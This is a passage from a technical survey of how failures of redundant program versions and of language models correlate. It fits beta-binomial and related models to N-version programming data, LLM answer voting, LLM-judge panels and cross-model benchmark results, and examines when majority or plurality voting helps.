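They also studied *community error recovery*, in which the system compares the versions at checkpoints while they run and uses data from the others to repair those that have gone wrong. They found that it appears effective only when failures are lightly correlated. A checkpoint can identify the correct output but fail to repair the wrong versions, or it can corrupt versions that were right.

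Suppose that each checkpoint copies the majority's data to all three versions. This helps when one version is wrong and does harm when two are wrong in the same way. At a mean error of 0.2, exactly one wrong version is 4 times as likely as exactly two if errors are independent. Correlation lowers this ratio to 2.5 under Beta(1, 4) and 1.5 under Beta(0.2, 0.8).

Knight and Leveson's published counts allow a direct check of the beta-binomial. The method of moments gives μ = 0.00070 and ρ = 0.018, or α ≈ 0.039 and β ≈ 55. Even this small correlation matters because errors are so rare. If one version fails, the probability that another fails is also about 0.018, which is 26 times the average failure rate.

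| Versions failing on an input | Observed inputs | Expected if independent | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,206 | 18,708 | 12,703 |
| 2 | 551 | 126 | 2,138 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.5 | 458 |
| 4 or more | 361 | less than 0.01 | 141 |

The beta-binomial is much closer than independence for three or more failures, but it predicts nearly four times as many inputs with exactly two failures as were observed. Other values of α and β would not fix this, because the recurrence given earlier implies that, with 27 voters, P(3)/P(2) can be at most 1.34 times P(2)/P(1). In the data, P(3)/P(2) is 17 times P(2)/P(1). The counts look like a mixture of mistakes peculiar to one version and a smaller number that affect several at once. The versions also had very unequal failure rates, and one produced just over half of all failures.

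The consequences for voting depend on panel size. The next table gives majority failures per million inputs, averaged over all possible panels drawn from the 27 versions.

| | One version | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if independent | 702 | 1.1 | 0.0016 |
| Observed | 702 | 37 | 9.6 |
| Beta-binomial | 702 | 38 | 4.3 |

The model is accurate for three versions because the probability that a majority fails depends mainly on how often pairs fail together, which the fit reproduces. For five versions, that probability depends mainly on how often three fail together, and the model predicts less than half the true figure.

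In these data, no more than eight versions ever failed together, so any panel of 17 or more would have had a correct majority on every input. The probability of a wrong majority therefore falls to zero as panels grow, rather than levelling off above it.

Engineers also applied the beta-binomial to hardware. Kim and Shin used it in *Modeling of Externally-Induced/Common-Cause Faults in Fault-Tolerant Systems* for computer modules that share an environment, where electromagnetic interference can disrupt several at once. They found few published data on such faults, so they fitted the model to simulations. It matched them much better than the binomial did, but this is weak evidence about real hardware because every faulty module in the simulations raised the probability of a fault in the next one by a fixed amount, which closely resembles the Pólya urn that generates the beta-binomial.

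### Versions built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws all versions from one population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions developed by different methods. A method might prescribe a particular programming language or way of testing. Each has its own *difficulty function*: θ_A(x) is the probability that a random program written by method A fails on input x. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, give the probability that a version from method A and one from method B both fail on a random input:

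P(both fail) = μ_A μ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If both versions come from the same method, the covariance is Var(θ), as in the basic model. If the methods differ, the covariance can be negative, because inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other.

Suppose that method A behaves like the two coins from the first section, with a failure probability of 0.6 on 20% of inputs and 0.1 on the rest, so that two of its versions both fail on 8% of inputs. Method B has the same failure rates, but a different 20% of inputs are hard for it. One version from each method both fail on

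0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3%

of inputs, which is below the 4% expected from independent failures. The error correlation between the two versions is −0.06.

Mixing methods also improves majority voting. If the hard inputs for method C are a third, separate 20% of inputs, the majority of one version from each method fails on 8.2% of inputs, compared with 15.2% for three versions from method A and 10.4% for independent failures. In a large panel divided equally among the three methods, at most 27% of versions fail on any input, so the majority's failure rate no longer levels off at 20%, as it does with method A alone.

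If one version is written by method A and another by method B, the rate at which both fail together is at most the average of the rates for two versions from A and two from B. This is because θ_A θ_B is at most (θ_A² + θ_B²)/2 on every input, where θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that a version from each method fails on that input. But if B is much less reliable than A, the mixed pair can still fail together more often than two versions from A. For systems that need two of three versions to work, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mixture that did not depend on conditions nobody can verify in practice.

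### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program by nominally different methods. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. The 200 acceptance tests were passed by 48 of the resulting programs, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs.

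The failures of the other 21 versions were far from independent. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence. In each of Python, Rust and Pascal, at least two versions failed together on 419 inputs. The main mistake, which many programs made, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, as the specification required. Changing the language or the agent did not make these inputs easier, which would be necessary for diverse methods to produce negative correlation.

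Voting still helped: a majority of three versions failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single version. Part of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program. Without that program, single versions would have failed on 173 inputs on average.

The averages also imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. A random panel of three includes at least two of those 18 with probability 0.313, so its majority fails on an average of 0.313 × 419 = 131 inputs. With five versions the average would fall only to about 111, because 18 out of 48 is fairly close to one half. The majority of all 48 would never fail on these inputs, since 27 versions are always right. Ron and colleagues acknowledge that results from a single specification may not generalise, and they generated only one program for each combination.

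In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages. They used three prompting strategies: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of language and prompt, for a total of 900 programs per problem. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

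If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of a problem's T tests, and their failures are independent, they would both fail the same F₁F₂/T tests on average. The actual number of shared failures exceeded this by an average of 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases.

Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes by panels of programs. A panel passed a test if more than half of its programs passed, and it solved a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Only about 68% of all the retained programs passed every test, so the 0.88 probably depends on how the average weights the problems or which tests it includes.

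Dividing the actual gain from voting by the gain that independent failures would have produced separates the effect of shared failures from the quality of the programs. This ratio was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, so voting produced less than half of the gain possible with independent failures. For five programs, the ratio was 0.24 when all came from the same model, 0.37 when they shared a language, and 0.42 when they shared a prompting strategy. Using different models therefore helped most, although no combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone.

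The calculation treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, so it cannot distinguish a difficult test from a blind spot that only some models share. Nogueira and colleagues partly addressed this by analysing edge cases separately and inspecting about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw of using totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged.

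Nogueira and colleagues consider contest problems a favourable setting for independence, because the specifications are precise and each problem has one correct behaviour. The problems date from 2021, so some models may have seen them in training. But memorised solutions would usually be correct, so they could not explain why incorrect programs fail on the same tests. None of the twelve models was among the largest frontier systems, so stronger models could share fewer errors or different ones.

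The choice of problems prevents any estimate of a plateau for programming tasks in general. Nogueira and colleagues began with 1,651 problems. They excluded 824 as too difficult, because fewer than half of an earlier set of programs passed at least a third of the tests, and another 342 as too easy. This selection removed many of the problems that most programs get wrong, and those problems determine the plateau.

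## Fits to repeated answers and judgements from language models

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times under identical conditions, so researchers can measure its error rate θ on each item almost directly and compare the distribution of θ across items with the beta distribution. In experiments with redundant programs, they have to infer how hard an input is from a few dozen versions of unequal quality.

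### Where the correlation comes from

Bay and Yearick analysed two public logs of repeated answers to mathematics problems. In the first log, two of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, answered every problem 10,000 times. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, the error correlation ρ was 0.47 for the smaller model and 0.41 for the larger. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, it was 0.48 for the smaller and 0.61 for the larger.

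Besides differences in difficulty, this correlation could come from something about a particular run, such as the state of the server, that made all of its answers better or worse. Bay and Yearick tested this with the second log, in which a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered the 500 competition problems of MATH-500 in five separate runs, giving 256 answers to each problem in each run. They measured how much the success rate on each problem varied between runs, then subtracted the variation expected by chance from 256 independent answers with a fixed success rate. The remainder corresponds to a correlation of 0.0007.

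If ρ_b is the correlation due to differences between problems and ρ_w is the correlation within a problem, the total is

ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b)ρ_w.

In this log ρ_b is 0.402, so the runs add less than 0.001. The measurement confirms that a fixed model's answers to the same problem are practically independent. It does not show why some problems are hard for this model or whether other models fail on them too.

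The same log provides a check on the beta distribution. A single answer is wrong 73% of the time. A beta distribution with this mean and a correlation of 0.40 has a plateau of 0.78, meaning that a majority of a very large number of answers would be wrong on 78% of problems. Bay and Yearick found that more than half of the answers were wrong on 80% of problems, so the two-parameter beta distribution predicts the majority's failure rate to within about two percentage points.

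Taking the majority of this model's answers is therefore less reliable than asking it once. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) also proves the earlier result that, under a beta distribution, the majority of a large group is more accurate than a single voter if the mean error is below one half. The result reverses when the mean error is above one half, as it is here.

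### Counts with two peaks

BetaConform is a method for estimating how often a majority of language-model judges will be wrong from a small number of labelled items. Huaizhi Qu and colleagues present it in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*. They tested it on eleven datasets:

- HaluEval, TruthfulQA and HalluDial, on detecting false statements
- PRM800K, BIG-bench and TRAM, on reasoning
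- JudgeBench, RewardBench and LLMBar, on agreement with human preferences
- ICE-Score and COMP-Analysis, on scoring

The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and InternLM-2.5-20B, in panels of 1 to 11 votes.

Qu and colleagues describe the panels as ensembles of up to 11 models, but they used only five models and report each result under the name of a single model. They also sampled at a temperature of 1, which lets a model's answers vary between draws. The votes in a panel are therefore almost certainly repeated verdicts from one model.

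The observed counts have one peak near all correct and another near all wrong (see the section on computing majority failure). Qu and colleagues also compared majority error at different panel sizes for Llama-3.3-70B on HaluEval and GPT-4 on JudgeBench. Under the binomial formula, the error should fall steadily as votes are added, but the measured error stayed about the same.

To reproduce the two peaks, BetaConform mixes two beta-binomial distributions, one for easy items and one for hard items:

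P(K = k) = w P₁(K = k) + (1 − w) P₂(K = k),

where w is the share of items in the first group. Majority failure is the same weighted average of the two groups' failure rates. Nobody knows in advance which group an item belongs to, so the fitting program uses *expectation maximisation*, which alternates between two steps. It first calculates the probability that each item belongs to each group, given the current parameters. It then updates the parameters, counting each item towards a group in proportion to that probability.

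The update formulas set one parameter of each beta distribution to the group's weighted total of correct votes and the other to its weighted total of wrong votes. With 50 items, 11 votes per item and half of the weight in each group, the two parameters of a group add up to 275. The correlation within each group is then 1/276, so the fitted model is almost exactly a mixture of two binomials. As votes are added, the model's probability of a wrong majority approaches the share of items in the hard group, provided that the judge is wrong more than half the time on those items.

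The next table shows the gap between predicted and actual majority error, in percentage points, averaged over all datasets and panel sizes. Qu and colleagues tested the single beta-binomial only on the three open-weight models.

| Judge | Binomial | One beta-binomial | Mixture of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.8 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 13.1 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| InternLM-2.5-20B | 15.0 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
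| GPT-3.5 | 9.8 | – | 7.4 |
| GPT-4 | 10.9 | – | 6.4 |

The mixture was more accurate than the binomial in 51 of the 55 combinations of judge and dataset, and more accurate than the single beta-binomial in 25 of 33. For Llama-3.3-70B, a single beta-binomial was hardly better than the binomial.

These gaps are still large, and a simpler method would probably have done at least as well. The program labelled items one at a time and stopped when a further label barely changed a measure of how widely the counts were spread. This took about 43 to 53 labels on average, depending on the judge. Suppose an analyst simply counted how often the majority was wrong on n labelled items. If the true rate is p, the average error of this estimate is about

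0.8 √(p(1 − p)/n),

which is largest at p = 1/2. For 50 items it is at most 5.7 points, and for 43 items at most 6.1. The mixture's average gap is larger than the corresponding limit for every judge. Qu and colleagues mention counting but reject it as too sensitive to which items happen to be in the sample, and their tables do not include it.

With only ten labelled items, BetaConform can also use parameters from other datasets, giving more weight to datasets with similar text. This reduced the average gap by between 0.1 and 3.7 points for four of the five judges and increased it by 0.6 points for GPT-3.5. The smallest gap was 3.4 points, for Llama-3.3-70B on TruthfulQA, but the judges' average gaps using parameters from other datasets ranged from 10.8 to 13.6 points.

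### Predicting larger votes from a few answers

A fitted distribution is more useful when the panel of interest is larger than any in the data. In the test described earlier, Yu and colleagues extrapolated from four answers to 32, and the beta-binomial's predictions were off by 3 to 5 percentage points.

This extrapolation depends mostly on the beta assumption, because by Liu's theorem four votes per item determine the probability of majority failure only for panels of up to four. The remaining gap therefore reflects both sampling error and the difference between the beta distribution and the true one. It was measured on one set of school mathematics problems with three models, so it may be larger for other problems or models.

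Yu and colleagues also varied the prompt template for five models on twelve benchmarks. This reduced the correlation between a model's answers in 55 of the 60 model-benchmark pairs, by 16% on average. A reduction of this size would help only modestly. At a mean error of 0.2, lowering ρ from 0.50 to 0.42 lowers the beta-binomial plateau from 0.169 to 0.154, if the new prompts do not change the mean error.

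Since accuracy levels off early, a developer can save money by drawing fewer answers. Yu and colleagues propose a rule that estimates the correlation from four answers per question and uses it to choose the panel size. Across mathematics, question answering and language understanding, the chosen panels were 96% to 103% as accurate as 32 votes.

In all of these accuracies, a vote counts as correct only if more than half of the answers are correct. A deployed system would normally return the most common answer instead, which is right at least as often.

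### The limit for the most common answer

As one model answers an item more times, a plurality vote settles on the model's most likely answer, even if that answer's probability is below one half. Bay and Yearick conclude that the vote's accuracy approaches the share of items whose most likely answer is correct, if no item has a tie for most likely answer.

This limit depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Let c be the share of a model's wrong answers to an item that goes to the most popular wrong answer. The correct answer has probability 1 − θ and its strongest rival has probability cθ, so the correct answer wins in the long run if

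1 − θ > cθ, or θ < 1/(1 + c).

If c is the same on every item, plurality failure approaches P(θ > 1/(1 + c)). When all wrong votes go to one answer, as they must on a yes-or-no question, c = 1 and the limit is P(θ > 1/2), the beta-binomial plateau. The plurality and majority limits are also equal when no items, or a negligible share of them, have θ between 1/2 and 1/(1 + c), because the two rules give different results only on those items.

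Under Beta(1, 4), P(θ > 1/(1 + c)) = (c/(1 + c))⁴. The probability that the plurality answer is wrong therefore approaches 1/16 if all wrong votes agree, 1/81 if they split evenly between two answers, and 1/256 if they split evenly among three. The error correlation ρ is 1/6 in all three cases because it depends only on whether answers are right or wrong.

The limits can be far apart, as the next table shows for Bay and Yearick's logs. The beta-binomial column is calculated from the mean error and the correlation, and the last column is the error rate at which the plurality vote levelled off.

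| Problems | Model | Single answer wrong | ρ | Majority failure, beta-binomial plateau | Plurality vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

On MATH-500, a single answer is right 27% of the time. The most common answer is right on 45% of problems, but a majority of answers is right on only 20%. On a quarter of the problems, the correct answer wins with less than half of the votes because the wrong answers differ from one another. For the strongest model in the table, the plurality and majority limits differ by only about one percentage point.

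On 12% of the MATH-500 problems, all 256 of the model's answers were wrong. On another 43%, the model gave the correct answer at least once but gave some wrong answer more often, so more votes cannot fix those problems.

The number of votes needed to identify the most probable answer depends on the gap in probability between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one. If the correct answer leads by δ, Fortuna and Bertalanič show that the probability of the wrong answer getting at least as many of N votes is at most exp(−Nδ²/2). *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) roughly estimates that, when the two leading answers each have a probability near one half, about 4/δ² votes are needed to identify the leader with 95% confidence. A gap of 0.1 would take 400 votes, and a gap of 0.5 only 16. On MATH-500, the plurality vote had nearly reached its limit by 64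 answers, which suggests that small gaps are uncommon there.

The advantage of a plurality vote shrinks when wrong answers become more concentrated, as they did when Althoubi turned on a model's reasoning mode. But reasoning can also reduce the number of errors, so it doesn't necessarily make the vote less accurate overall.

### Items that the model never answers correctly

The beta distribution leaves no room for items that a model always gets wrong. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, add them. In their model, a share A of the items is solvable, with success rates that follow a beta distribution, and the model never answers the remaining 1 − A correctly. If c is the same on every solvable item, plurality failure approaches

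(1 − A) + A × P(θ > 1/(1 + c)),

where θ is the error rate on a solvable item. With c = 1, this is the limit for majority failure. If 2% of items are impossible and the others follow Beta(1, 4), it is 0.02 + 0.98/16 = 0.081, compared with 0.0625 without the impossible items. The all-wrong rate levels off at 2% instead of falling to zero.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues applied this model to the two Llama 3 models' answers on MATH, from the same log that Bay and Yearick used. They chose α, β and A to match the share of problems with at least one correct answer as the number of attempts grew. They then chose c so that the formula's limit equalled the accuracy at which voting levelled off. They assumed that each problem has nine possible wrong answers, each less popular than the one before by a constant factor.

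The plateau is therefore an input to this fit, so agreement with it is not evidence for the model. Only the shape of the curve before the plateau tests the model. Predicting the plateau would require estimating c from the wrong answers themselves, and a table of right and wrong marks does not record what those answers were.

The fitted declining popularities imply that the most common wrong answer receives 41% of the larger model's errors and 27% of the smaller one's. If c is this share, the correct answer wins with more than c/(1 + c) of the votes, which is 29% for the larger model and 21% for the smaller. Assuming that more than half of the votes must be correct would greatly underestimate the accuracy of voting with either model.

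The assumption that c is the same on every item is doubtful. Some problems contain a trap that leads most attempts to the same wrong answer, while on others the model makes a different mistake each time. If traps are more common among hard problems, c rises with θ. The correct answer then loses the vote on some hard problems where it would win if c were constant.

The share of impossible items is also hard to estimate. An item that the model solves once in a million attempts looks the same in this log as one it never solves. Even in a model without impossible items, the tail is sensitive to the correlation, ρ. With the mean error and correlation that Bay and Yearick report for Llama-3-8B on MATH, a beta distribution predicts that all 10,000 answers are wrong on 5.5% of problems. Lowering ρ from 0.48 to 0.41, the lower end of its 95% interval, reduces the prediction to 2.5%. The observed figure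 was 2%. Predicting how often every answer will be wrong therefore requires far more precise estimates than predicting how often the majority will be wrong.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

Zhang and Martinez's model, introduced in the section on computing majority failure, can be fitted without an answer key. It is a *latent-class model* in which good items, which deserve acceptance, and bad items form two hidden classes, each with its own beta-binomial distribution.

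The model has four unknowns: the share of good items, the average acceptance rates for good and bad items, and the shared correlation ρ. With N ratings per item, the number of acceptances can take N + 1 values. The frequencies of these values must add up to 1, so the data provide N independent numbers. The model therefore needs at least four ratings per item.

A simpler version uses binomial distributions, which assumes that repeated verdicts on an item are independent once its class is known. If a judge accepts 20% of bad items on average and rates each item five times, the binomial version implies that it will accept only one bad item in 3,125 all five times. With a correlation of 0.5, near the lower end of the values that Zhang and Martinez measured, the beta-binomial gives one in 17. The binomial version therefore makes unanimously accepted items look almost certainly good, and its estimates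 are far too confident. Zhang and Martinez found that intervals from the beta-binomial version contained the true values far more often.

Even so, the beta-binomial version tended to underestimate total error. Without an answer key, only disagreement among ratings distinguishes a mistaken judge from a reliable one, and unanimous errors produce no disagreement. Suppose a judge repeatedly rates 1,000 items, 600 good and 400 bad. It always accepts the good items and 100 of the bad ones, and always rejects the other 300. Its error rate is 10%, but the table of votes shows 700 unanimous acceptances and 300 unanimous rejections. A perfect judge would produce the same table from 700 good items and 300 bad ones. More ratings from the same judge would not help, because they would repeat the earlier ones.

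Real judges disagree with themselves on some items, and the beta-binomial version uses those items to estimate the number of unanimous errors. With an average error of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, it predicts about 18 unanimously wrong items for every 100 with split verdicts. If the judge also has a blind spot, such as a type of bad item that it always accepts, the resulting errors add to those the beta distribution predicts. The fit can account for the extra unanimous acceptances by raising its estimate of the share of good items, which makes its estimated error rate too low.

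The problem gets worse as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.93, the highest that Zhang and Martinez measured, a judge with an average error of 0.2 that rates each item five times gives split verdicts on fewer than 5% of items and is unanimously wrong on about 18%. Nearly all of its errors are therefore on items where its votes are unanimous, as they are when it is confident and correct.

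A second judge can reveal some of these errors, but only where it does not make the same mistakes as the first. A small number of human labels is more reliable, as long as some are for unanimous items. In the example with 1,000 items, checking 100 of the 700 unanimous acceptances at random would uncover about 14 bad ones. If a similar check of the rejections found no mistakes, the estimated error rate would be about 10%, with a margin of roughly 5 percentage points from the check on acceptances. Labelling only the items on which the judge's repeated answers differed would find none of these errors.

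## How often different language models fail together on benchmarks

Other models can outvote an error that one model repeats in every answer, but only if most of them avoid it. Public benchmarks show how often this happens, because many models have answered the same questions and their answers can be checked against a key. Researchers summarise these results with different statistics, and only some of them can be used to calculate the error correlation ρ and, from it, the probability that a majority is wrong.

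### Agreement on the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on Stanford's HELM benchmark. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average pair matched 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on HELM, compared with the 12.7% and 33% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options.

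Accurate models matched more often than weak ones, even in a regression that controlled for developer. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same developer added 2 points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face questions, where sharing a base architecture added another 8. A panel of the best available models will therefore tend to make few errors, but those errors will be more alike.

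These match rates don't determine ρ because they leave out how often both models are wrong. If two models err independently but choose the same wrong option whenever both are wrong, their match rate is 100% even though ρ is 0. The match rate can also be 0% when ρ is 1, if the models fail on exactly the same questions but always choose different wrong options.

The match rate helps show how much better a plurality vote can be than a majority vote. Suppose that on every HELM question, one wrong option attracts a share c of the wrong answers and the other two split the rest equally. Two wrong answers then match with probability c² + (1 − c)²/2, which equals the 60% match rate when c is about 0.755. By the rule from the previous section, the correct answer wins a large plurality vote if θ is below 1/(1 + c), or 0.57. Only questions with θ between 0.50 and 0.57 would have a wrong majority but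 a correct plurality. This is a rough guide because c varies between real questions.

Leaderboards can also contain near-duplicate models. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models.

### Two panels that the beta-binomial fits

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli, reports ρ as the phi coefficient. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among 100 people. The average ρ over the 36 pairs of models was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. An unlimited number of models with this correlation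 would be equivalent to only 2.6. On two other sets of sentences and a test of preferences between answers, ρ was between 0.33 and 0.44.

Asking the judges to reason step by step raised ρ to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three sets of sentences. The comparison favours people because the answer key records what most of them said, so most people cannot be wrong on a question with two possible labels.

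The judges' mean error rate was 0.325. With ρ = 0.391, this gives a beta distribution with α ≈ 0.51 and β ≈ 1.05, whose predictions can be checked against the published results. All nine judges were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. Kohli's breakdown of the votes implies that five or more were wrong on 291.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, by Rubén Manrique and colleagues, reports how many of its 305 multiple-choice questions various numbers of models got right, but not the correlation between the models' errors. The 15 models had a mean error of 0.254 and were all right on 95 questions. A beta-binomial matches both figures if ρ is about 0.38, and the fitted distribution predicts how many questions nearly all of the models got wrong.

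| Panel and outcome | Independent errors | Beta-binomial | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges: all right | 29 | 288 | 290 |
| Nine judges: majority wrong | 132 | 291 | 291 |
| Nine judges: all wrong | less than 0.1 | 47 | 51 |
| 15 models on law: all right | 4 | 95 (fitted) | 95 |
| 15 models on law: one to three right | less than 0.1 | 20 | 22 |
| 15 models on law: all wrong | less than 0.1 | 5 | 5 |

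The model's exact match to the judges' majority failures is partly luck, since sampling error alone is about 14 items. But its two parameters describe both panels well across the whole distribution. As more similar judges are added, the majority failure rate levels off at 28.1%, only about one percentage point better than with the nine judges.

Both fits use the same questions and models for estimating the parameters and checking the result, so they test whether a beta distribution matches the shape of the data, but not whether it predicts results on new questions or with new models.

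The law benchmark also gives a looser check on the vote. The fitted model predicts eight or more wrong votes out of 15 on 20.7% of the questions and nine or more on 17.1%. The correct answer can still win with exactly eight wrong votes if the wrong voters choose different answers, so the predicted failure rate lies between the two figures, or slightly lower. The vote was wrong on 15.7% of questions, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 20%. If the voters had erred independently with the same mean error, a majority would have been wrong on only 1.9%.

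In the simulation from the first section, Kohli found that a panel of independent judges would be right on about 94% of items, 22 points more than the real panel. In the table, independence reduces majority failure by only 16 points, from 29.1% to 13.2%. The gap is larger in the simulation because independent judges who err often split between the two wrong labels, so the correct label can win with four of the nine votes. Real judges rarely split that way, and the correct label won with fewer than five votes on only 11 of the 1,000 items, sometimes only after a tie-break. The 22 points therefore reflect how often judges choose the same wrong label as well as how often they fail on the same items.

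### Voting against the best single model

In both panels, the vote was more accurate than the average member. On Colombian law, it beat the average model by 10 points and trailed the best by 6. In Kohli's panel of judges, the vote beat the best member by only 0.2 points on the main set of sentences and trailed it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two sets.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help*, by Josef Chen, compares the majority vote of three models with the best of the three, for every possible group of three from a pool of 15. On average, the vote was 10 points less accurate on MMLU-Pro and 2 points less accurate on a mixture of easier benchmarks. When models differ in ability, two weaker ones often outvote a stronger one.

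To separate the effect of correlation from that of unequal accuracy, Chen chose six models that answered 74% to 86.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. The average correlation between them was 0.42, compared with 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model. With three votes each, the mixed panel was more accurate than the best model asked repeatedly in all 60 random splits of the data, by an average of 2.7 points.

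A beta-binomial with a mean error of 0.2 predicts that lowering ρ from 0.80 to 0.42 produces a gain of 2.1 points. The comparison is approximate because the repeated answers came from the best model, which had a lower error rate than the average member of the mixed panel. On MATH-500, where different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, the gain was 2.0 points and was not statistically significant.

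### Questions that defeat every model

If every model is wrong on an item, voting cannot produce the right answer, nor can any other method that returns one of the models' answers. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) counted such items for commercial systems that recognised emotions in faces, spoken commands, or positive and negative opinions in text. On each of their eleven datasets, the three systems tested all failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one text dataset, the systems had error rates of 11%, 15% and 18%, and all three failed on 6.5% of items, compared with the 0.3% expected if errors were independent.

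Later versions of the systems did little to fix these shared failures, which did not fall in proportion to individual errors. When a system improved from one year to the next, an average of 27% of its earlier errors were on items that both of the others had also got wrong, but only 10% of the errors it corrected were on such items.

Chen provides the main test of whether a fitted model can predict the all-wrong rate for language models. Chen tested as many as 67 models from 21 developers on hard questions, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and small open-weight models. All 67 models answered 330 of the MATH-500 problems, and all 67 were wrong on the same 17 (5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%).

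Chen compared these counts with the normal threshold model, fitted to how often pairs of models failed together.

| Benchmark | Models | Items | All wrong | Latent correlation | Normal model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 5.2% | 0.78 | 2.1% |
| Hardest problems in MATH | 67 | 298 | 4.4% | 0.69 | 0.5% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 7.9% | 0.51 | 2.6% |

On MATH-500, the observed rate is about 2.5 times the prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. Giving each pair of models its own latent correlation raises the prediction only to 2.3%. Chen also tried a Clayton copula, which assigns a higher probability than the normal model to a whole pool failing together. It predicts 2.6%, half the observed rate. In random subsets of the pool, the ratio of observed to predicted rises with the number of models, from 1 with two models, where the fit guarantees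 agreement, to 2.5 with all 67.

Using the error correlation instead of the latent correlation makes this gap look much larger. On MATH-500, the error correlation was 0.53, which lowers the predicted all-wrong rate to 0.16%, so the observed rate appears to be 32 times the predicted rate. Chen reports making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis. Readers who see a very large excess of joint failures over a normal model should first check which correlation was used in the model.

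### Common shocks and the limits of pairwise data

Chen attributes the excess to a common shock that makes every model fail on the same small share of questions. As the pool grows, the all-wrong rate levels off at that share, but the rate in the normal model falls to zero, so the ratio of the first rate to the second increases without limit.

However, a common shock cannot be the main source of the correlation. The best model was right on 83.6% of the MATH-500 problems, so the mean error was at least 0.164. If the models were equally accurate and shocks alone produced a correlation of 0.53, the formula from the earlier section implies that every model would fail on at least 9% of the problems, which is above the observed 5.2% and outside its interval. On the programming problems, where the mean error was 0.55 and ρ was 0.27, shocks alone would make all models fail on 25% of problems, three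 times the observed rate. Since the normal model predicts too few of these failures and the pure shock model predicts too many, a model that adds a few impossible items to a smooth range of difficulty would fit better, as in the model of Ellis-Mohr and colleagues for repeated answers.

Chen also proves that no statistic calculated from pairs of models can determine the all-wrong rate for three or more. The proof compares two panels of three voters who are each wrong half the time. In the first, all three are right with probability 1/4 and exactly two are wrong with probability 3/4. In the second, exactly one is wrong with probability 3/4 and all three are wrong with probability 1/4. In both panels, any two voters are both wrong with probability 1/4, so ρ is 0. But the all-wrong rate is 0 in the first panel and 1/4 in the second.

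The probability that a majority fails also differs, at 3/4 in the first panel and 1/4 in the second. Neither panel could arise if all voters had the same error probability on a given item and erred independently given that probability. But even under that assumption, the mean error and pairwise correlation ρ don't determine how often all voters fail. At a mean error of 0.2 and ρ = 1/6, three voters all fail on 2.9% of items under the Beta(1, 4) model and on 4.4% under the common-shock model.

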